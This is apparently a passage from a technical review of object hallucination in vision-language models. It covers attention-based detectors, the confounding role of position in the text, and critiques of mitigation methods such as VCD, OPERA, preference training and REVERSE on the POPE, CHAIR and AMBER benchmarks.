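Attention clearly adds information beyond position and repetition. The last row is less informative because attention falls as the text gets longer, so it can serve as a proxy for position. In a stricter test, the main network still had an AUROC of 0.877 when trained and tested on data balanced by position. Repetition may have contributed to that score, but the result suggests that attention in individual heads predicts hallucination at a given position.

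The detector was much weaker on unusual cases. For hallucinated objects near the start of a description and real ones near the end, it was right 62.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.7 per cent for a network trained without balancing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. All of these results are correlations, so they don't show that the heads HaloProbe uses cause the hallucinations.

### Position as a competing detector

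In an independent study, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested position alone as a hallucination detector and reached a similar conclusion. They compared it with seven published methods on 5,000 COCO images, counting only the first mention of each object. One of the seven, internal confidence, uses the logit lens to measure how strongly any visual token predicts the object's name.

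| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B (AUROC) | LLaVA-1.5-13B (AUROC) | Qwen3-VL-8B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| SVAR | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.793 |
| Internal confidence | 0.786 | 0.748 | 0.691 |

On both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a word's position in the description alone predicted hallucination slightly better than its total attention to the image. On the newer Qwen3-VL, total attention was the better predictor.

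Chen and colleagues then tested what affects SVAR. For objects in the fifth sentence or later of LLaVA-1.5-13B's descriptions, they deleted all the earlier sentences, which made the objects score as less likely to be hallucinations. Replacing those sentences with uninformative text had much less effect. They attribute about 93 per cent of the change in SVAR to position. They also replaced the image with a blank grey one while keeping the original description. SVAR's performance hardly changed, so it could not have depended much on the image's content.

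Finally, they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the text, and SVAR did little better than chance. This supports the idea that late mentions are usually unreliable because they concern objects that are hard to see, though the new prompt may also have changed the descriptions in other ways.

Chen and colleagues found that adding SVAR and another attention measure to position did not improve detection on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Adding methods that compare the word with the image's internal vectors did improve it, and adding internal confidence improved it further. This is compatible with HaloProbe's results, because SVAR averages over the heads that HaloProbe keeps separate.

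### What the attended patches contain

The content of the attended patches may distinguish real from hallucinated objects better than the amount of attention does. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and looked at layers 20 to 27, later than the layers where Jiang and colleagues found the clearest difference. The amount of attention in these layers was similar for real and hallucinated objects. But when the logit lens was applied to the patches the model attended to, it usually returned a matching word for a real object and an unrelated word for a hallucinated one. In one example, the model wrote "cell phone" while attending to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone.

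They turned this into a detector that decodes the three visual tokens with the most attention and checks whether any of the resulting words is close in meaning to the object's name. Its F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR. They did not control for position in this comparison, so some of the detector's success could come from objects mentioned late being small and hard to decode.

Wang and colleagues also covered the most attended image patches and had the model write the description again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, which suggests that something in those patches had prompted them, such as a round, pale shape that the model called a bowl. The other third remained, and attention moved to different patches. Wang and colleagues attribute these remaining objects to expectations from the context, as when a model mentions a microwave in a kitchen that has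 none. The two-to-one split is only a rough guide to the causes, because a model may drop an object from a rewritten description for reasons unrelated to the covered patches.

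## Methods that reduce hallucination in these models

Most methods for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are based on a theory of its cause, so each one also tests that theory. For visual contrastive decoding, the proposed cause is the language prior; for OPERA, another decoding method, it is the model's excessive reliance on a few words of its own text. A lower hallucination rate supports the theory only if nothing simpler explains it, and several published gains have simpler explanations, such as a switch to greedy decoding or a change in how often the model answers "yes".

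### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced a method (VCD) that needs no training. At every step the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the image v and once with a copy v′ covered in random noise. VCD then combines the two scores:

$$p_{\text{VCD}}(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\,s(y \mid v) - \alpha\,s(y \mid v')\bigr]$$

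Here s is a word's score before the softmax, and α sets the strength of the correction. The noisy image should give the model little visual information, so a word that still scores well probably comes from patterns learned in training. In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, the picture shows a black banana. As they add noise, "black" becomes less probable, and "yellow" and "green" become more probable.

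Suppose the model has written "next to the plate is a", and the picture contains a glass but no fork. With the clear image, "fork" scores 3.0 and "glass" 2.8. With the noisy image, "fork" still scores 2.8, because forks usually go with plates, but "glass" drops to 1.8. If α is 1, the new score is 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 for "fork" and 2 × 2.8 − 1.8 = 3.8 for "glass". If these were the only two words, the probability of "fork" would fall from 55 to 35 per cent.

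The subtraction can also promote an absurd word that happened to score very badly with the noisy image. To prevent this, VCD first discards every word whose probability with the clear image is less than a fraction β of the top word's. Leng and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1. (NoLan, the remedy from Ren and colleagues, makes a similar comparison but removes the image altogether.)

These are their POPE results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images. The last column follows from the precision and recall they report.

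| Version | Decoding | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Present objects confirmed (%) | Absent objects confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampling | 83.3 | 81.3 | 72.8 | 6.2 |
| Random | VCD | 87.7 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 7.8 |
| Popular | Sampling | 81.9 | 80.1 | 72.8 | 9.1 |
| Popular | VCD | 85.4 | 85.1 | 83.3 | 12.5 |
| Adversarial | Sampling | 79.0 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 14.8 |
| Adversarial | VCD | 80.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 21.5 |

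Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy and F1 on every version of the test, but it also made the model hallucinate more, confirming a larger share of objects that weren't in the image. The whole gain came from missing fewer real objects, and Leng and colleagues also attribute LLaVA-1.5's higher F1 mainly to recall.

The baseline is also weak because it samples words, as Ren and colleagues' baseline did. In the paper's supplement, greedy decoding alone raised accuracy on the random version from 83.3 to 87.1 per cent, which is most of VCD's gain. Adding VCD to greedy decoding raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, but it also raised the share of absent objects that the model wrongly confirmed from about 2 to 8 per cent.

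### The 2025 critique

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang argue that VCD and two related methods improve POPE scores without reducing hallucination. They attribute the higher scores to a shift towards "yes" answers and to the rule that discards improbable words.

They first checked how adding noise to the image changes the model's answers. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2 per cent of the time with clear images and 28.2 per cent with noisy ones. The accuracy figures imply that noise cut the share of present objects it confirmed from 76 to 55 per cent, and the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed from 2.1 to 1.5 per cent. On these questions, noise therefore made the model miss more objects rather than invent more, contrary to what VCD's theory requires. Because the noisy-image scores lean towards "no", subtracting them pushes the answer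 towards "yes".

Pushing the model toward "yes" helps only if too many of its answers were "no". On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B already had a yes-rate of 54.0 per cent. VCD raised it to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

As a control, Yin, Si and Wang tried two crude ways of getting more "yes" answers. One adds a request to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. All results below use greedy decoding on COCO images, and the last column is derived from accuracy and yes-rate.

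| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy, random (%) | Yes-rate, random (%) | Accuracy, adversarial (%) | Yes-rate, adversarial (%) | Absent objects confirmed, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1 | 39.2 | 83.6 | 42.6 | 9 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 81.9 | 53.1 | 21 |
| Request to answer "yes" | 87.6 | 40.2 | 83.7 | 44.0 | 10 |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.6 | 50.1 | 17 |

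Changing borderline answers to "yes" beat VCD on both versions, although it uses no second image and does not address the language prior. POPE's labelling errors may also inflate the scores of any method that produces more "yes" answers, since some false ones are marked correct.

The second explanation concerns experiments that sample words. Asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent. Sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. VCD's rule discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. The threshold here is 9.12 per cent, so "yes" is discarded and sampling always gives "no", as greedy decoding would.

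To measure this effect, Yin, Si and Wang applied the rule without any subtraction. On GQA images, the rule alone raised accuracy by 1.3 points on the popular version and 1.2 on the adversarial one, while full VCD raised it by 1.4 and 1.3. On the random version, the rule added 1.6 points and VCD added 2.8, so their conclusion that the rule explains nearly all of VCD's gain is too strong for that version. VCD also raised the yes-rate there by 6.9 points, which may account for the rest of its gain.

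Bendre and colleagues later tested an even simpler control, adding the same number to the score for "yes" on all 9,000 COCO questions. The best number gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, against 85.5 per cent for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tried. VCD pushed the model further towards "yes" on 96.5 per cent of the questions where it was already hallucinating.

They also compared descriptions of 500 COCO images, generated with the prompt "Describe this image in detail." and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The table gives CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, and its last two columns are for newer models.

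| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | InternVL3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with improbable words discarded | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD did worse than plain greedy decoding on every model, and worse than its own filtering rule without the subtraction. Bendre and colleagues also found that VCD raised the scores of most hallucinated words it produced. Raising every word's score by the same amount would not change the probabilities, but on LLaVA-1.5 the average rise was larger for hallucinated objects (0.45) than for real ones (0.21), the opposite of what a method for suppressing false objects should do.

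The best evidence for VCD is still the result in its own supplement, where it improved on greedy decoding by 1.4 points. Greedy decoding therefore can't account for all of VCD's improvement, but a higher yes-rate may still explain this gain, since it came with more than three times as many false "yes" answers.

### Asking the model to check its answer

A prompt can also make the model more likely to answer "no". In *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) told LLaVA-1.5-7B to verify the visual evidence before answering. They counted how many wrong POPE answers this corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

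| POPE version | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Change in yes-rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88 | 89 | −6.4 |
| Popular | 113 | 91 | −5.4 |
| Adversarial | 198 | 92 | −8.8 |

On the adversarial version, precision and recall imply that the prompt reduced yes answers from 30 to 19 per cent for absent objects and from 90 to 84 per cent for present ones. Unlike VCD, the prompt reduced false yeses, but on the random version it introduced as many errors as it corrected.

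Whether it helps to push a model towards "yes" or "no" depends on how often it already answers "yes", and that differs between papers. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to about 60 per cent of the adversarial questions in this test and 42.6 per cent in Yin, Si and Wang's. A push towards "no" would improve the first result, and a push towards "yes" could improve the second.

On 500 random-version questions, the prompt also lowered the share of attention on the image in 29 of the model's 32 layers. A model can therefore give fewer false yeses without paying more attention to the image. Huang, Zhang and Yu suggest that the instruction itself drew the attention and made the model more cautious.

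### OPERA's penalty and step back

*OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that, in long descriptions, some tokens receive strong attention from every word that follows. These are often tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. Huang and colleagues call them summary tokens and suggest that the model uses them to condense the earlier text, and loses details of the image as it comes to rely on them. After mentioning a road, for example, it might add cars that are not there.

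OPERA reports that hallucinations often began within ten tokens of an attention pattern in which later tokens attend heavily to a single "summary" token, and that CHAIR scores rose as more summary tokens accumulated. But summary tokens accumulate as the text gets longer, and hallucinations are more frequent later in the text anyway, so the rise in CHAIR scores is weak evidence that the summary tokens are responsible.

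OPERA works within beam search. For each candidate text it looks at a window of recently generated tokens and asks whether they all attend to the same earlier one:

$$\phi = \max_{c}\ \prod_{i=c}^{t-1} \sigma\,\omega_{i,c}$$

Here ω<sub>i,c</sub> is token i's attention weight on token c, and σ is a scaling factor of 50. If four tokens in a row each put a weight of 0.04 on a full stop, the scaled weights are 2 and their product is 16. With weights of 0.01, the product is only about 0.06. OPERA subtracts the penalty φ from the candidate's score, so candidate texts with a strong pattern are less likely to be chosen.

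The pattern only becomes visible after several more words, when every candidate may already contain the false object. OPERA therefore has a second step. If the strongest column stays on the same summary token for at least 15 recent decoding steps, OPERA returns to that token and chooses a different next word.

Huang and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on 500 COCO images with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." Each cell gives CHAIR<sub>S</sub> and then CHAIR<sub>I</sub>, in per cent.

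| Model | Token limit | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 512 | 45.0, 14.7 | 48.8, 13.9 | 44.6, 12.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64 | 20.6, 6.2 | 18.8, 5.9 | 14.2, 5.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 512 | 31.8, 9.9 | 30.6, 9.5 | 26.2, 9.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64 | 24.2, 8.2 | 23.6, 7.8 | 22.6, 8.2 |

For LLaVA-1.5's full descriptions, OPERA's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> was four points lower than beam search's but almost the same as greedy decoding's. Letting each beam consider eight candidate words instead of five raised it to 49.0 per cent, which removed the gain over beam search. For MiniGPT-4, OPERA produced fewer descriptions with a false object than beam search did, but the share of false mentions was the same. Most of the benefit came from the penalty. With the penalty but not the step back, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> was 45.2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and 27.4 per cent for MiniGPT-4.

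On POPE, most of OPERA's improvement over greedy decoding comes from beam search. MiniGPT-4's average F1 was 58.5 with greedy decoding, 70.3 with beam search and 73.3 with OPERA. For LLaVA-1.5, the scores were 82.2, 84.9 and 85.4. Huang and colleagues say they expected little improvement on POPE because its short answers end before the attention pattern can form.

### Other groups' tests of VCD and OPERA

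Xu, Ding and colleagues compared both methods with their own, SADI, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (2026). SADI modifies the intervention that Jiang and colleagues used to raise attention to the image. For each image patch, it takes the median attention score across heads and raises the scores of heads that deviate from it. A few extreme heads affect the median less than the average that Jiang and colleagues used.

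The table shows results with a 512-token limit. F1 is for the objects mentioned, and the last column gives decoding time for LLaVA-1.5 relative to the unmodified model.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, F1 | MiniGPT-4-7B, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (%) | MiniGPT-4-7B, F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 53.0 | 76.7 | 31.8 | 71.1 | 1 |
| Beam search | 55.6 | 77.5 | 29.2 | 71.2 | Not given |
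| VCD | 58.6 | 72.8 | 41.4 | 68.2 | 2.1–2.4 |
| OPERA | 45.6 | 79.1 | 25.4 | 71.2 | 3.4–4.0 |
| SADI | 20.4 | 76.4 | 19.2 | 70.4 | 1.08 |

VCD made descriptions worse on both models, which agrees with the critique. OPERA did better than in its own paper, with a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> ten points below beam search and a higher F1 on LLaVA-1.5. But when Xu and colleagues cut the descriptions at 64 tokens, OPERA scored 19.0 per cent and beam search 17.6, the opposite of the order Huang and colleagues reported. OPERA therefore seems to help LLaVA-1.5 mainly in long descriptions, and decoding takes three to four times as long.

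The same paper's POPE comparison is less reliable. Its average F1 scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 (79.65) and VCD (84.52) exactly match the averages of Leng and colleagues' sampling results, whereas SADI's score of 86.7 uses greedy decoding. The LLaVA-1.5 developers measured 85.9 for the unmodified model. Compared with that figure, SADI's lead drops from seven points to less than one, and VCD scores below the baseline.

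VCD has one favourable result on MiniGPT-4. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that VCD raised MiniGPT-4's score on MME's existence questions from 108 to 125 out of 200, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 105 to 100. OPERA lowered both scores, to 72 and 88. The prompt asked for a description before the answer. A few questions could account for MiniGPT-4's 17-point gain.

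### Training on preferences

Preference training changes the model's weights instead of its decoding. Each example has one request and two answers, a better and a worse one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), training minimises

$$-\log S\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{p(y^{+})}{p_0(y^{+})} - \log\frac{p(y^{-})}{p_0(y^{-})}\right]\right)$$

where y<sup>+</sup> is the better answer, y<sup>−</sup> the worse one, p the model in training and p<sub>0</sub> the original model. S is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ sets how strongly the preferences count. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket is log 4, or 1.39. With λ at 0.1, the loss is then 0.626.

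Ordinary instruction tuning only raises the probability of its example answers, while a preference pair can also lower the probability of a particular mistake. If the two descriptions in a pair are the same except that the worse one adds a knife that isn't in the image, the pair trains the model directly against mentioning the knife.

HA-DPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) to reduce hallucination. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) lists HA-DPO's results on LLaVA-1.5-7B alongside those of other trained methods. These include EOS, which penalises long descriptions in training, and the paper's own method, REVERSE, at two settings of a threshold τ.

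| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, COCO (%) | CHAIR<sub>I</sub>, COCO (%) | Coverage, AMBER (%) | Descriptions with a hallucination, AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50.0 | 15.4 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| HA-DPO | 38.2 | 11.0 | 49.8 | 30.9 |
| EOS | 40.2 | 12.3 | 49.1 | 22.7 |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | 37.0 | 10.3 | 52.2 | 30.4 |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.0003 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 10.2 |

HA-DPO reduced both CHAIR scores by about a quarter, and its coverage on AMBER was only 1.2 points lower, so a general reluctance to mention objects can't easily explain the result. Wu and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure HA-DPO's effect on other abilities, though, and preference training can do more damage there. Khayatan and colleagues' preference training, for example, made LLaVA-1.5-7B much less accurate on questions with true premises.

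EOS nearly matched HA-DPO on COCO and had a lower hallucination rate on AMBER. Teaching the model to stop sooner may therefore achieve much of what preference training does, with a similarly small loss of coverage.

### Fewer false objects or fewer objects

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) points out that most studies of these methods focus on hallucination rates and do little to measure how informative the answers are. This matters for REVERSE, for example, because its users can choose the balance between reducing hallucination and keeping answers informative.

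Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 1.3 million examples in which special markers label phrases as correct or false. They made the false phrases by altering answers in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. If the probability of the "false" marker passes a threshold τ while the trained model is writing, the model returns to the last phrase it marked as correct and tries again. After repeated failures, it goes back to the previous sentence boundary. Like OPERA, this method can remove an object the model has already written, but the trigger is a learned judgement rather than an attention pattern.

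With τ at 0.003, hallucination fell and coverage rose slightly. With τ at 0.0003, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> dropped to 13.6 per cent, but coverage fell by almost half. The second setting is better if judged by CHAIR alone, but on AMBER its descriptions leave out nearly three quarters of the objects.

SADI's loss is smaller but not zero. CHAIR<sub>I</sub> on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 15.6 to 4.9 per cent while F1 stayed the same, so precision must have risen and recall must have fallen. Song and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Jiang and colleagues' intervention. Shorter text cannot explain all of SADI's effect. With a 64-token limit, which makes lengths similar, SADI still reduced CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 23.8 to 15.4 per cent, and F1 fell by only 0.6.

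Xu and colleagues also tried a variant of SADI that lowers attention to background patches. They rejected it because its CHAIR<sub>S</sub> was higher than SADI's, at 31.6 per cent in the variant's mildest form. But its F1 was 77.8, above both SADI's and the unmodified model's. The variant is arguably better than SADI because it removed many false objects and also improved the overall balance of precision and recall.

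Some papers use BLEU, which measures how much wording a caption shares with human captions, to show that quality has not suffered. The 2026 method in *Beyond Global Editing* reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 7.1 per cent with greedy decoding to 4.9 per cent, with a comparable BLEU score. BLEU does not measure which objects a caption covers, so a stable score cannot rule out that captions mention fewer of the objects in the image.

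### Whether the gains carry over to newer models

Wu and colleagues tested REVERSE on two other models besides LLaVA-1.5. The table uses the milder threshold for each.

| Model | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> before and after (%) | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> before and after (%) | Coverage before and after, AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0, 37.0 | 15.4, 10.3 | 51.0, 52.2 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 52.0, 42.4 | 14.4, 12.2 | 53.1, 54.8 |
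| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.8, 39.4 | 12.2, 10.5 | 51.7, 51.5 |

CHAIR<sub>I</sub> fell by a third on LLaVA-1.5 but by only about 15 per cent on the other two models, Qwen2.5-VL and an updated LLaVA with a newer language model. The Qwen2.5-VL result is not directly comparable, because the model's original instruction data is not public and Wu and colleagues gave it a much smaller set of examples.

*CausalLens*, a 2026 method, strengthens selected attention heads in the middle layers and subtracts the contribution of the system prompt, the fixed text at the start of the input. On adversarial COCO questions, it reached an F1 of 85.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, one point above the developers' figure for the unmodified model. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it scored 87.1 on the same questions, compared with 86.9 for VAF, the earlier method from *ClearSight*. It may not improve on the unmodified Qwen2-VL, since *See Different,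 Think Better* reports an accuracy of 87.3 per cent for that model.

*CausalLens* also gives little support for its theory that the middle layers are the critical ones. Applying the method to the first, middle or last third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers changed F1 by less than half a point.

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal vectors of newer models modestly reduced hallucination in descriptions. With greedy decoding, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 47.4 to 43.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4 to 26.4 per cent on InternVL3. These reductions are much smaller than those reported for attention methods on LLaVA-1.5. Bendre and colleagues' baseline for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also with greedy decoding, was 22.8 per cent, less than half of 47.4, so test conditions can affect the score far more than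 the correction does.
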